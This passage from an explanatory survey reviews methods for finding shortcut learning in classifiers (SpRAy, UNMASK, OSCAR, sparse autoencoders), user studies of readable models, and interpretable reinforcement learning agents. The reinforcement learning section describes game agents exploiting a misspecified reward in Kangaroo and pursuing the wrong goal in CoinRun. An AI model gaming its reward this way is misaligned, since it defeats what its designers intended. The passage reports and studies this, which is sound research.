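Lapuschkin and colleagues introduced spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which groups similar heat maps so that a person can look at a few groups instead of thousands of pictures. LRP first makes a heat map for every picture of a class. The software shrinks the maps to the same small size and measures how similar they are. It then uses spectral clustering, which links each map to the ones most like it and looks for groups with strong links inside them and weak links between them.

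To estimate the number of groups, the software computes the eigenvalues of a matrix built from the links. If the maps formed three groups with no links between them, three eigenvalues would be zero. Real groups are rarely so separate, so the analyst looks for a few small eigenvalues followed by a jump, called an eigengap. A person then inspects each group and decides whether the model should be using what the group's maps highlight.

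SpRAy sorted the Fisher vector classifier's heat maps for horse pictures into four groups. The maps in one group highlighted a horse and rider, and those in another highlighted hurdles and other riding equipment. The other two groups highlighted the copyright tag, one in upright pictures and one in wide ones. SpRAy also revealed that the neural network used padding to recognise aeroplanes, which the researchers had missed when they looked through heat maps for all 20 classes by hand. Nobody had planted either shortcut, and the researchers changed the pictures to confirm that the models used them.

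With the original method, people had to infer the groups from the eigenvalues. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) made this easier by showing each heat map as a point on a two-dimensional plot, where groups appear as clusters.

Delzer and Bender tested SpRAy under harder conditions, using it to sort pictures by whether they contained a known shortcut. In most of their datasets, each group that contradicted the shortcut had only 8 of the 800 training pictures. SpRAy worked poorly with such small groups and with complex shortcuts, such as a person's gender, which a network can infer from the hair, chin, eyebrows and make-up together. For some datasets, Delzer and Bender found usable groups only after extensive tuning, and they doubt that someone who did not already know about the shortcut could have found them.

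### Shortcuts that the user does not suspect

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether explanations reveal a shortcut to someone who is not looking for it. They added a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to one class of images in sets of hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. For example, they put the tag on the hand X-rays of all children who had not reached puberty.

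To check that a model had learned the shortcut, they added the signal to pictures that the model had put in other classes. A model counted as a shortcut model if more than 85% of these pictures moved to the marked class, and as a normal model if fewer than 10% did. They then compared heat maps using a similarity score that is close to 0 for unrelated images and 1 for identical ones. For the tag in hand X-rays, the four heat-map methods had these average scores:

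| Maps compared | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backprop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut model on tagged X-rays, and a map of the tag alone | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Normal model on tagged X-rays, and a map of the tag alone | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Shortcut model and normal model, both on untagged X-rays | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

The maps highlighted the tag when the model relied on it (first row), but they also partly highlighted it when the model did not use it (second row), which would be a false alarm. On the dog photographs, the gradient method's maps resembled the tag slightly more for the normal model (0.76) than for the shortcut model (0.71).

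The third row represents a user who sees only untagged X-rays. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps would not alert this user. For three of the methods, the two models' maps were only weakly similar, so someone who compared them might suspect that the models differed. However, an engineer usually has only the suspect model, and a map of an untagged X-ray can't highlight the tag. The blurred background was even harder to detect, because the heat maps did not reliably show that a model relied on it even when the pictures contained it.

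The study also tested two other kinds of explanation. TCAV measures how strongly a model's output responds to a concept the user supplies. It finds the direction in the network's internal activity that separates pictures with the concept from pictures without it, then checks whether moving in that direction raises the score for a class. TCAV detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers supplied them as concepts, and it gave fewer false alarms than the heat maps. When they supplied only ordinary medical concepts, TCAV could not distinguish the shortcut model from the normal one.

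The other method ranks training pictures by their influence on a prediction. For a tagged picture, the shortcut model's list contained more tagged training pictures, but the user still had to choose a tagged picture and notice what the listed pictures had in common.

Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. They answered on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). For shortcut models, the median answers were:

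| Explanation shown | Not warned about shortcuts | Warned about shortcuts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad heat maps | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training pictures | 3 | 3 |

Explanations seem to have made people more doubtful, since the median rating fell from 4 to 3 even without a warning. But 3 is the middle of the scale, and only people who had both TCAV and a warning rejected the shortcut models.

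Nobody had suspected the horse tag before Lapuschkin and colleagues discovered it, but they had pictures containing the tag, and SpRAy grouped those pictures together. Adebayo and colleagues' measure for unknown shortcuts instead assumes that the user has only pictures without the signal. Explanations can therefore reveal an unsuspected shortcut if it is visible and appears in enough of the pictures someone inspects.

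*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues, more optimistically, that some explanations may be effective for detecting unknown shortcuts. Like Adebayo and colleagues, it compares explanations of models with and without a shortcut. A measurable difference between the two sets of explanations shows that they contain some information about the shortcut, but a person looking at only one set may still not recognise the shortcut.

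### Automating the guess in text

Newer methods use language models to suggest possible shortcuts. In UNMASK, the system that Ravuru and Srivastava applied to BERT and RoBERTa, a language model reads training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns. It writes each pattern as a short piece of code, such as a check for the word "never", that can run on every example. UNMASK keeps the patterns that are associated with a label in one part of the data and again in another.

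To find out whether a classifier uses a pattern, UNMASK first takes examples where the pattern is present but its usual label is wrong, and checks whether the classifier chooses that label unusually often. Patterns that pass go on to a rewriting test, where one language model removes the pattern and a second checks the result. If removing the pattern reliably lowers the probability of its usual label, UNMASK concludes that the classifier uses the pattern. In an audit of 100 accepted rewrites, 94 still had the correct label.

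One of the ten patterns was "always" or "every" in the first sentence together with "never" or "no" in the second. It multiplied the odds of its associated label by about 10, but this last test did not show that either BERT or RoBERTa relied on it.

The shortcuts in this study were natural, and the rewrites tested by intervention whether the models used them. Ravuru and Srivastava chose BERT and RoBERTa because earlier research had established which shortcuts these models used, so the results could be checked against it. However, the language model that proposed patterns may have learned about these shortcuts from published papers, so rediscovering them is weaker evidence that UNMASK would find shortcuts nobody has described.

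UNMASK was also tested on a collection of online comments labelled as toxic or not toxic. Its patterns included words for six of the eight demographic groups that the dataset tracks, but not "male" or "female". A simpler method that ranked single words found only insults. All ten of UNMASK's patterns affected both classifiers when UNMASK removed patterns that occurred together, and nine still passed the test on BERT when it removed one pattern at a time.

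UNMASK found no pattern that BERT exploited on film reviews, where the candidates were mostly words of praise or criticism. BERT may still use such words, because a good classifier should predict "positive" even after a rewrite replaces "wonderful" with another expression of praise.

UNMASK can find only shortcuts that a short piece of code can express, so it cannot find shortcuts such as a topic or a writing style. A rewrite may change more than the pattern, so the measured effect may not come from the pattern alone.

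### Naming shortcuts in sound

Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026), in *Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers by Discovering Recurring Concepts*, turned explanations of individual recordings into short lists of words. Their classifiers had to recognise applause, dogs, birds, cars and liquids. To create a shortcut for applause, they selected applause clips that also contained laughter to train one classifier, and applause clips without laughter to train another. They did the same for dogs and clocks, birds and wind, cars and male speech, and liquids and female speech. The paired sounds occurred together naturally in the recordings.

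The method divides a clip into 100-millisecond pieces, silences some or replaces them with noise, and measures how the classifier's output changes. It keeps roughly the most important tenth of the clip, and six audio-language models describe what they hear in it. Another language model reads the descriptions of 30 clips per class and extracts recurring concepts. The method keeps a concept if it came from the descriptions of at least three of the six audio models.

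Four of the five classifiers trained on the biased clips scored significantly worse on clips without the accompanying sound. The liquid classifier's average recall, for example, fell from 0.847 to 0.579. The method clearly identified three of these four shortcuts: "laughter" for applause, "male speech" for cars and "speaking" for liquids. For birds, where the accompanying sound was wind, it produced only "continuous sound". It did not report a clock for the dog classifier, which showed no sign of having learned that shortcut.

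Bolaños and colleagues tested whether a classifier used the shortcut by comparing different clips with and without the accompanying sound, rather than removing the sound from the same clip, so the clips could also differ in other ways. For birds, the biased classifier's recall was 0.176 lower on clips without wind, but a classifier trained without wind also did 0.083 worse on them, so about half of the drop may have come from harder clips. For cars and liquids, the classifiers trained without the accompanying sound did almost equally well on both sets, so the evidence for those shortcuts is stronger.

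The words also need interpretation. The clean applause classifier's list included "beep" and "explosion". Bolaños and colleagues think the audio models mislabeled cut-off music as a beep and dense applause as an explosion. The method can find a shortcut that nobody had suspected, but someone must then listen to the clips. It would probably have trouble detecting a faint hum from one microphone, because the hum would be in every piece of the clip and the audio models might not describe it.

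### Locating shortcuts in medical images

Some shortcuts are not visible objects that a person could recognise. A network can often predict a patient's sex from a chest X-ray or brain scan, even when clinicians cannot say which part of the image reveals it. If one sex has a disease more often in the training data, the network can use sex as a shortcut to predict the disease.

*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) introduces OSCAR for such cases. OSCAR compares three networks: the one under test, one trained to predict sex, and a baseline trained to predict the disease from data with a similar disease rate for each sex. It divides the images into regions and uses heat maps to rank them by importance to each network.

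All three networks may rank the middle of a chest X-ray highly because the lungs are there. OSCAR therefore takes the disease and sex networks' rankings, removes the part that the baseline's ranking can explain, and correlates what is left. Suppose the baseline's ranking predicts that a region will be tenth for both networks, but both rank it third. That region raises the correlation, which suggests that the disease network relies on the same areas as the sex network.

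The researchers selected training images to create strong associations. In the chest X-ray data, the label was fluid around the lungs, and 9,950 of the 10,000 training images followed the link between sex and label. A ResNet50 network had a correlation of 0.91 on these data, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. The correlation was 0.96 for hair colour and gender in face photographs, and 0.89 for Alzheimer's disease and sex in brain scans. The correlations fell as the researchers added more images that broke the association.

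OSCAR does not require anyone to mark the shortcut in an image, but someone has to suspect that the shortcut involves sex and record the sex of every patient. Its correlations also do not prove that the network uses a region. But Achara and colleagues reduced differences between groups by weakening the identified regions when the network made its predictions, and this intervention is some evidence that the regions matter.

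A single map for the whole dataset can hide shortcuts that appear in different places in different images. Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026), in *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups*, therefore made two maps for each image, one for the suspected shortcut and one for the intended task, and sorted the pairs into groups. They tested this on five datasets, including Waterbirds, faces and chest X-rays. The shortcuts included deliberately created backgrounds and associations from medical data. Some groups had much higher error rates than others, so an auditor could check those images first.

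In this study, covering or suppressing the task regions made predictions substantially worse, which shows that the networks relied on them. Suppressing the shortcut regions while strengthening the task regions generally reduced the differences between subgroups. Because this intervention changes both sets of regions, the improvement alone does not show how much the networks relied on the shortcut regions. A region can also score highly on the maps when both networks give it less importance than expected, so a bright area on a shortcut map is not always a region the network relies on.

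### Sparse autoencoders as detectors

A sparse autoencoder, as used in XNNTab, represents the network's internal activity, rather than its heat maps, using features of which only a few are active at a time. It is trained to reconstruct the original activity from these features. To look for a shortcut in a horse classifier, an analyst would find the features most active when the classifier predicts "horse" and look at the pictures that activate each one most strongly. If the pictures for one feature all have a copyright tag, that feature probably represents the tag.

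The analyst does not have to suspect the tag beforehand, which is the main advantage over a probe, since a probe can detect only a property that someone chose in advance. Probes, like any method that only detects what a network represents, also cannot show whether the network uses that information for its predictions. Achara and colleagues trained a probe to detect sex or gender in the networks they had tested with OSCAR. On chest X-rays, its AUC was 0.924 for the ResNet50 with the strong shortcut and 0.909 for the balanced baseline, although the baseline did much better on its worst group. The baseline still represented sex, but depended on it much less for its predictions. A sparse autoencoder feature for sex would be no better evidence of dependence unless the analyst also changed that feature and saw the prediction change.

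Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, argue that even such interventions are often unreliable. Changing one feature can affect several behaviours, and the same change may work on one input but not on a similar one. The features also depend on the data used to train the autoencoder. In one case they describe, researchers used chat conversations to find a language model's feature for refusing requests, but the feature did not generalise to ordinary web text.

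This is a particular problem for shortcuts, which are dangerous mainly when the data change. Lee and colleagues imagine a translation model trained on text in which every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor. A neuron that leads the model to choose the masculine "el doctor" could represent either "doctor" or "male". More examples of the same kind would fit both meanings, and only a sentence about a female doctor, or a man with another job, could show which is right. An analyst who interpreted the neuron from the training data could easily report a bias that did not exist, or miss one that did.

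Even if its features are named correctly, a sparse autoencoder can miss a shortcut that it fails to reconstruct or that it spreads over many features with no obvious meaning.

### Testing without an explanation

When a dataset has labels for the suspected shortcut, subgroup accuracy is a simpler test. Achara and colleagues used worst-group accuracy to check OSCAR. On faces and chest X-rays, this accuracy was much lower for the biased networks than for the balanced ones, and it rose as they made the training data more balanced. OSCAR needs the same labels, so it mainly adds information about where in the image the shortcut may be.

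The subgroup test has to use held-out examples. Delzer and Bender's networks often classified the smallest groups perfectly in training, but worst-group accuracy on new pictures was sometimes below 10%. With only two pictures from such a group in the validation data, its accuracy can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. A low score can also come from something other than a shortcut, such as poorer image quality in one group, so a comparison model trained on balanced data is useful.

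Counterfactual edits test more directly whether a model uses a shortcut. Adebayo and colleagues established which of their models had learned the tag without using explanations, by adding it to new pictures and counting how many predictions changed. For a visible shortcut that someone already suspects, this is a clearer test than a heat map, which may highlight the tag even when the model ignores it. Explanations are most useful earlier, when nobody knows what to edit.

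Software can also choose the edit, and Delzer and Bender describe methods that find the smallest realistic change that reverses a model's decision. If a model stops predicting "smiling" when only the watermark changes, an expert can see the fault without having suspected it. The share of edits that the expert agrees changed the true class measures how far the model relies on the right features. Delzer and Bender used a second network in place of the expert, so their experiment does not show how well people would judge the edits. The software has to learn to produce realistic pictures, which takes a lot of computing power and may be difficult when there are few examples.

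All of these methods could miss some shortcuts. Suppose a scanner slightly changes the contrast of every X-ray it takes, and the hospital did not record which scanner took each image. The heat maps might highlight only the lungs, nobody could calculate accuracy for each scanner, and a realistic edit might change the contrast too little for an expert to see.

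## Do people notice faults in a model they can read?

The pneumonia team of the 1990s found the asthma rule but missed a larger effect for chest pain that was probably visible in their model. Case reports cannot show how often people miss visible faults, because researchers can report only the faults they find. Experiments can measure this if the experimenters know what is wrong with a model before they show it to people.

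### A model that overvalues bathrooms

Goldstein, Hofman and colleagues, in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), ran four experiments with 3,800 people in total, recruited through Amazon's website for small paid tasks. Participants estimated apartment prices on New York's Upper West Side with help from a linear model. Everyone saw eight facts about each apartment, such as its floor area and number of bathrooms. For some people the model used only those two features, and for others it used all eight. About half of the participants saw the model's weights (the "clear" model), and the rest saw only its predictions (the black box). The researchers made the models give the same predictions for nearly every apartment, so that only the presentation differed.

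The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, however small the apartment. The researchers invented the last apartment in the test, which had one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet, and the model priced it much too high. Anyone who was shown the clear model could see the $350,000 next to the number of bathrooms.

In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those with a clear model priced this apartment at about $1.43 million on average, and those with a black box at about $1.3 million. So the people who could see why the model was wrong corrected less of its error. The published test statistics imply a small difference, about 0.19 standard deviations. In the second experiment, 750 people saw the same apartments at a tenth of the price, closer to typical American prices, and the difference was about 0.34 standard deviations.

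People predicted the model's output best when it had two weights and they could see both. Their guesses were off by $132,000 on average, compared with $206,000 to $261,000 in the other groups, and people who saw all eight weights did worst. In Lipton's terms, the clear two-feature model was the easiest to simulate, but this did not help people catch its mistake.

Having any model made people more accurate on ordinary apartments. But on a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, which the model also overpriced, people with a model did worse than people without one. They probably started from the model's price and adjusted it too little.

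### What a warning changes

Goldstein's team had two possible explanations for the clear model's disadvantage. Participants had to guess the model's price before they saw it, and those with a clear model may have guessed the inflated price more accurately and then stuck to it. The weights on the screen may also have distracted them from the apartment's odd layout. In the third experiment, 1,000 people priced every apartment themselves before they saw the model, and the researchers found no disadvantage for the clear model.

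The fourth experiment, with 800 people, left out the guessing step. Half of them saw a message that flagged the unusual apartments as possible outliers. The model overpriced both of the apartments below, so a lower average is better.

| Model and message | 726 sq ft, three bathrooms | 350 sq ft, three bathrooms |
|---|---|---|
| Clear, no message | $1.43 million | $1.03 million |
| Black box, no message | $1.32 million | $0.92 million |
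| Clear, with message | $1.27 million | $0.89 million |
| Black box, with message | $1.27 million | $0.84 million |

Without the message, the clear model's disadvantage was about 0.37 standard deviations for the first apartment and 0.35 for the second, but neither difference was statistically significant when people saw the message. Nobody had guessed the model's price this time, so distraction is the more likely explanation, though Goldstein and colleagues did not measure what people looked at. They also point out that a person can lower the price without understanding why the model was wrong.

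They suggest training a second model to flag unusual cases. This could help with a strange apartment, but many shortcuts work on ordinary cases. If a classifier relies on a ward's marker, an X-ray with that marker looks like thousands of others in the training data, so the second model would not flag it.

### Data scientists and the spike at 38

The participants in these experiments were non-experts asked to price apartments rather than check a model. In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues gave 11 data scientists at a large technology company a task closer to their real work. The team included Caruana, a longtime advocate of GAMs, so it had no obvious interest in an unfavourable result.

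Each data scientist explored census records and a model that predicted who earned more than $50,000. Six of them used a GAM and its curves, and five used boosted trees with SHAP plots. The researchers had planted faults in the data. For example, they changed the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, the average age, as someone might do to fill in missing values. This made the predictions spike at 38. The researchers then asked the data scientists about each affected feature by name.

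| Planted fault | Data scientists who noticed |
|---|---|
| Filled-in ages | 4 of 11 |
| One type of employer under three names | 1 of 11 |
| Education recorded in two columns | 3 of 11 |
| Working hours divided into arbitrary ranges | 3 of 11 |

The scoring was generous, because any sign of confusion or suspicion, or a request for more tests, counted as noticing a problem. The data scientists did better on two general problems. Ten realised that a model trained on data from 1994 might not work today, and eight realised that they couldn't tell from 20 wrong predictions how to improve the model.

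They were still confident that they understood the plots, with an average rating of 5.6 out of 7. One GAM user saw the spike at 38 and accepted it: "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." This person read the curve correctly but took the spike as a fact about income when they should have questioned the data.

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with machine learning experience. Some saw plots with the feature names rearranged so that the least important features appeared most important. These people had less confidence in the model, and among them GAM users were more sceptical than SHAP users. But few people in any group mentioned a suspicion, and about two thirds of all participants leaned towards deploying the model.

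GAM users also answered more factual questions about the plots correctly than SHAP users did and found the task less demanding, so the curves seem easier to read. But only 1.9% of all participants could accurately explain what the score on a feature's plot meant.

People who had used machine learning for longer read the plots somewhat more accurately and were less willing to use the model. The correlation between experience and confidence in the model was modest (−0.27), and the researchers had not planned this analysis in advance. But one participant with two months' experience worried about the spike, while another with four years' experience saw nothing wrong with the rearranged plots.

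### Doctors who disagreed about the same curves

Someone can know how to build models without knowing what a curve should look like. In *An Evaluation of the Doctor-Interpretability of Generalized Additive Models with Interactions*, Hegselmann, Volkert and colleagues (2020) therefore tested 12 doctors from the anaesthesia and intensive care department of a German university hospital. The doctors watched a ten-minute video about GAMs and then examined four curves and four heat maps from a model that predicted deaths in hospital. The researchers had chosen these plots so that half agreed with medical knowledge and half contradicted it.

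The doctors first judged statements, for example that a breathing rate of 35 a minute carried a lower risk than a rate of 30. They were right about 83% of the 360 statements, compared with about 50% expected from guessing. Specialists did best, at 89%, and doctors still in training did worst, at 78%.

The doctors then decided whether the model should keep each curve or heat map. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.01, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. If every doctor had kept the four plausible plots and rejected the other four, alpha would have been 1. So although the doctors could mostly read the plots, they did not agree on which ones were faulty.

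Hegselmann and colleagues think the doctors applied different standards. Some kept a strange curve and intended to treat the predictions with caution, while others kept only curves that matched what they knew. Asking a hospital's doctors to agree on a standard first might remove some of this disagreement. But the researchers, whose team included a medical specialist, also found it difficult to decide whether some plots contradicted medical knowledge. Many of the heat maps showed only faint patterns, and some of the curves had sharp spikes.

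To keep the review manageable, the researchers cut the model from 714 features to 34 and limited it to 34 heat maps. That still left 68 terms, and each doctor saw only eight of them. The smaller model had an AUC of 0.850, compared with 0.872 for a GAM that used all the features.

### Are "interpretable" models easier to understand?

*It's Just Not That Simple* (Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues, 2022) tested whether people understand models that researchers call interpretable better than they understand black boxes. The study used two types of interpretable model and two black boxes, which were sometimes shown with SHAP explanations. The models either identified Portuguese students at risk of failing or predicted house prices in King County, Washington. Participants had to anticipate a model's output for a particular student or house, and to pick the feature that contributed most to an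 output.

With 160 observations for each kind of model in each setting, the researchers found no statistically significant difference between interpretable models and black boxes. The best results on both tasks came from people who worked with black boxes. Extra information helped only when it did not confuse people. For example, people who saw a decision tree often chose the feature at the top as the most important, whether or not it was. (In the earlier example of two drugs that work only as a pair, the best tree starts with drug A, but drug B matters just as much.)

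This is evidence that users may not find a tree or a linear model clear. But Bell and colleagues measured how well people understood what a model did, which they distinguish from understanding how it works. People often need to know how a model works to find a shortcut. Someone could correctly predict that a classifier will diagnose pneumonia in a very sick patient without suspecting that it relies on a marker in the corner of the X-ray.

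People also need to understand the features. In *Improving Explanations*, Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2026) asked people to rate how well they understood each feature in two datasets, one about customers leaving a telephone company and one about physical signs of smoking. They then kept the five best-understood of the ten most useful features in each dataset. They report that accuracy stayed high and consider the explanations clearer at face value, but they have yet to test this with users. Clear features are not always enough, because people who know what "asthma" means still needed medical knowledge to question the asthma rule.

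### Would experts with more time do better?

Defenders of interpretable models can reply that none of these participants were in the position of the pneumonia team, who had relevant expertise and were deciding whether to use a model on real patients. The studies offer some support for this. Goldstein's team noticed the fault with the bathrooms by reading the weights, and used it to design their test. Hegselmann's team removed 157 implausible measurements from their data after examining the model's curves. Both teams were studying the whole model when they found these faults, whereas Goldstein's participants were pricing one apartment at a time.

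The apartment experiments are therefore weak evidence about how experts audit a model. The study of 11 data scientists is a better test, because they could explore the data and the researchers pointed them to the right features. However, they had only one session and nothing at stake. The doctors had the medical knowledge, but they were new to GAMs and reviewed the plots individually. No study here gave people with both kinds of expertise enough time to work together.

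The experts' successes don't settle the question either. In a fair test, researchers would plant faults in a model and give it to teams of doctors and data scientists for several days. They would count how many faults each team found and how many sound curves it rejected. Other teams would do the same task with a black-box model and SHAP, so that the researchers could measure how much the readable model helped.

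The existing results suggest that people's expectations before they look at a model affect whether they notice its faults. The message about outliers helped because people learned from it which apartments to distrust. A question about the age feature was less specific, and most of the data scientists answered it without becoming suspicious. A general warning may not help much by itself, as Adebayo and colleagues found with explanations of image classifiers. Goldstein and colleagues suggest asking people for their own prediction before they see the model's. A hospital could adapt this by having doctors sketch the curve they expect for each feature and then compare it with the one the model learned. Doctors would then find it harder to explain away a spike, though they might also reject a correct curve because it surprised them.

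Software could help decide which of several thousand terms deserve this much attention. Automated tests like those Lengerich and colleagues used should easily detect the spike at 38. Someone could also give a language model the numbers behind each curve and ask which parts conflict with medical knowledge, which would be much quicker than having a doctor read every term. But the language model could invent a plausible reason for the spike, as people do, so it would have to pass the same test with planted faults before a hospital relied on it.

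## Can interpretable agents and reward models expose a wrong reward?

The doctors and data scientists in these experiments checked models that had learned from labelled examples. A reinforcement learning agent learns from a reward instead, so a reader has to check both whether the reward is right and whether the agent learned the right lesson from it.

### How a reward drives learning

At each step, an agent observes the state of its surroundings (in a video game, what is on the screen) and chooses an action. Its policy is the rule that gives each action a probability in each state. Training makes an action more likely if it led to more total reward than the agent usually gets from that state, and less likely if it led to less. Suppose an agent goes left or right with equal probability, and going left eventually earns 3 points of reward and going right earns 1. The average is 2, so training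 makes left more likely. Training uses only these points, so it works the same way whether or not they measure what the designers wanted.

The Atari game Kangaroo is an example of reward misspecification. The player is a mother kangaroo who is supposed to climb to the top floor and rescue her joey. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues, 2024) reports that punching monkeys earns more points in total than climbing, so agents tend to stay on the bottom floor and punch.

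They also describe an example of goal misgeneralisation that Langosco and colleagues found in the game CoinRun. The agents had to reach a coin, which was always at the end of the level during training. When the researchers moved the coin, the agents avoided it and ran to the end of the level.

We can tell the two faults apart by checking whether the unwanted behaviour earns reward. In Kangaroo, the agent earns points for punching monkeys, so the reward is wrong, and someone could find the fault by reading the rewards. In CoinRun, the agent earns nothing for running past the coin, so the reward is right but the agent has learned the wrong goal, and someone would have to read the agent to find the fault.

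### Agents that act on named concepts

An ordinary deep agent for Atari games is a neural network that takes the last few frames of the screen and outputs an action. Delfosse and colleagues built successive concept bottleneck agents (SCoBots), which reach an action through steps that people can inspect:

1. An object extractor lists the objects on the screen and their properties, such as type, size, colour, and current and previous position.
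2. Fixed formulas calculate relations between objects, such as the vertical distance between a ball and a paddle.
3. A small neural network learns to choose actions from these numbers, using a standard reinforcement learning method called PPO.
4. A program called VIPER turns the trained network into a decision tree, which then plays the game.

For example, at one moment in the game Skiing, the tree steers right because the horizontal distance from the skier to the left flag is more than 15 pixels.

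A SCoBot's relations can't contain hidden extra information, as the bird models' score for "curved beak" could, because a fixed formula calculates each relation from the positions of the objects. The relations also help the decision tree, which tests one number at a time. Without a ready-made distance, it needs many splits to determine whether a ball is above a paddle. When Delfosse and colleagues left out the relations, the decision trees did worse in six of nine games, while agents that kept the neural network did significantly worse in only one.

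The table shows average scores from three training runs. For the guided SCoBots, the researchers removed concepts they considered irrelevant and, in some games, added rewards.

| Game | Random play | Human | Deep agent | SCoBot | Guided SCoBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 210 | 8,503 | 2,127 | 5,080 | 5,043 |
| Bowling | 23.1 | 160.7 | 102.2 | 106.6 | 137.4 |
| Boxing | 0.1 | 4.3 | 90.3 | 97.1 | 69.0 |
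| Freeway | 0 | 29.6 | 33.6 | 32.8 | 32.9 |
| Kangaroo | 52 | 3,035 | 790 | 2,777 | 4,050 |
| Pong | −20.7 | 14.6 | 16.4 | 17.2 | 17.5 |
| Seaquest | 68 | 20,182 | 837 | 1,055 | 2,411 |
| Skiing | −17,098 | −4,336 | −23,004 | −23,004 | −6,530 |
| Tennis | −23.8 | −8.3 | −0.9 | 2.4 | 0.0 |

Delfosse and colleagues conclude that SCoBots perform at least as well as deep agents, although the guided version did worse in Boxing. The comparison favours SCoBots because they received nearly perfect object positions from the game's memory, while the deep agents had to work from the picture. Simulated detection errors noticeably affected performance only in Kangaroo, but that test used agents that kept the neural network instead of the tree. The deep agents may also have been weak baselines. Deep agents scored 13,297 in Kangaroo and 10,433 in Asterix with an older version of the games and different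 training settings, but Delfosse and colleagues report no SCoBot scores for that version.

### The paddle in Pong

In Pong, two players hit a ball back and forth with paddles that move up and down. Delfosse and colleagues read the decisions of an unguided SCoBot and found that it largely ignored the ball and based its moves on the vertical distance between its own paddle and its opponent's.

They then found that the game makes the opponent follow the ball with a slight delay. Over 100,000 frames of random play, the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle had a correlation of 0.996. The ball also flickers on the screen, so they suggest that the paddle may be the more reliable cue.

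To test this, they made the opponent's paddle invisible while the opponent kept playing. The SCoBots and the deep agents had been beating the opponent easily, but both fell to the level of random play. Deep agents trained with another method, DQN, did about as badly. Heat maps of the deep agents had highlighted the ball and both paddles, so anyone checking the maps would have thought the agents were playing sensibly.

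Hiding the paddle also shows the deep agents images unlike any they trained on, which could explain part of the drop. Delfosse and colleagues therefore also tested a version of the game in which the opponent stays visible but stops moving after it returns the ball. They take the results from both versions as evidence against the heat maps.

The pneumonia team did not report testing whether its neural networks had learned the asthma rule. Delfosse and colleagues found the fault by reading one model, then confirmed that black-box models trained on the same game also had it.

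Researchers corrected the SCoBot's reliance on the opponent's paddle by deleting the paddle from its list of objects and retraining it. The retrained agent scored 17.5, compared with 17.2 for the original, and could also play when the paddle was invisible. The shortcut was therefore not necessary for a high score.

Delfosse and colleagues call the Pong agents' failure goal misalignment and compare it to CoinRun, but it looks more like an ordinary shortcut, in which an agent pursues the right goal using the wrong cue. The CoinRun agents still ran skilfully towards the wrong place, while the Pong agents could no longer play.

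The researchers could find the fault because "opponent's paddle" was on the list of objects. If a deep agent relied on something not on the list, such as a flicker in one corner of the screen, a SCoBot could not learn the same shortcut, so inspecting the SCoBot would not reveal it.

### Readable rewards can still surprise their designers

To correct the behaviour in Kangaroo, Delfosse and colleagues added a reward for moving towards the joey. The guided agents then completed the level every time. Anyone watching the game could notice the original fault without an interpretable agent, because the kangaroo punched monkeys and never climbed.

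It is also unclear how much of the problem was due to the reward. The guided agents scored 4,050 points, compared with 2,777 for the unguided SCoBots, so the unguided agents had not found the highest-scoring behaviour. They may have failed partly because they explored too little.

Skiing has a different problem, which is that its scoring makes it hard for an agent to learn which actions helped. The game takes away points as time passes and adjusts the score for the number of gates passed only at the end. Delfosse and colleagues added a reward based on the skier's horizontal distance from the next two flags, to encourage the agent to ski between them, but it learned to stand still there. After they added a reward for speed, the agent's score came close to a human's.

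The people training the agent wrote the faulty reward themselves, as a formula with two terms that they could read in full, but they did not foresee which behaviour would earn the most. A reader checking a prediction model has to judge whether each feature should affect the output. Checking a reward is much harder because the reader also has to imagine everything an agent might do to increase it.

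### How to learn a reward from preferences

For many tasks, nobody can write a formula for good behaviour. Developers instead show people two examples of behaviour, ask which is better, and train a reward model to predict the answers. Most use the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a person prefers A to B is

P(A preferred to B) = e^R(A) / (e^R(A) + e^R(B))

R(A) is A's total reward over all its steps. If A has a total of 3 and B has a total of 2, the predicted probability that a person prefers A is e³/(e³ + e²), or about 73%. If the person preferred A, the loss is −ln 0.73 = 0.31. If they preferred B, it is −ln 0.27 = 1.31, and training adjusts the reward model to raise B's total relative to A's.

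Only the difference between the totals matters, so adding 10 to both changes nothing. The comparisons also don't show why a person preferred A. If the better examples in the data tend to be longer, a reward for length also fits many of the comparisons.

### Rewards built as decision trees

Reward models are usually neural networks, but Bewley and Lecue (2021) used a decision tree in *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions*. The tree tests conditions on the agent's situation and action, such as whether its speed is at least 5, and each leaf gives a fixed reward per step.

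Their method first uses the comparisons to estimate an overall score for each example of behaviour. It then divides that score among the leaves, assuming that every step contributed equally. Each leaf's reward is therefore a weighted average of the examples' scores per step, with more weight on examples that spent more time in that leaf. The method keeps splitting leaves wherever a split best reduces the remaining error, up to a maximum tree size, and updates the tree when people make new comparisons.

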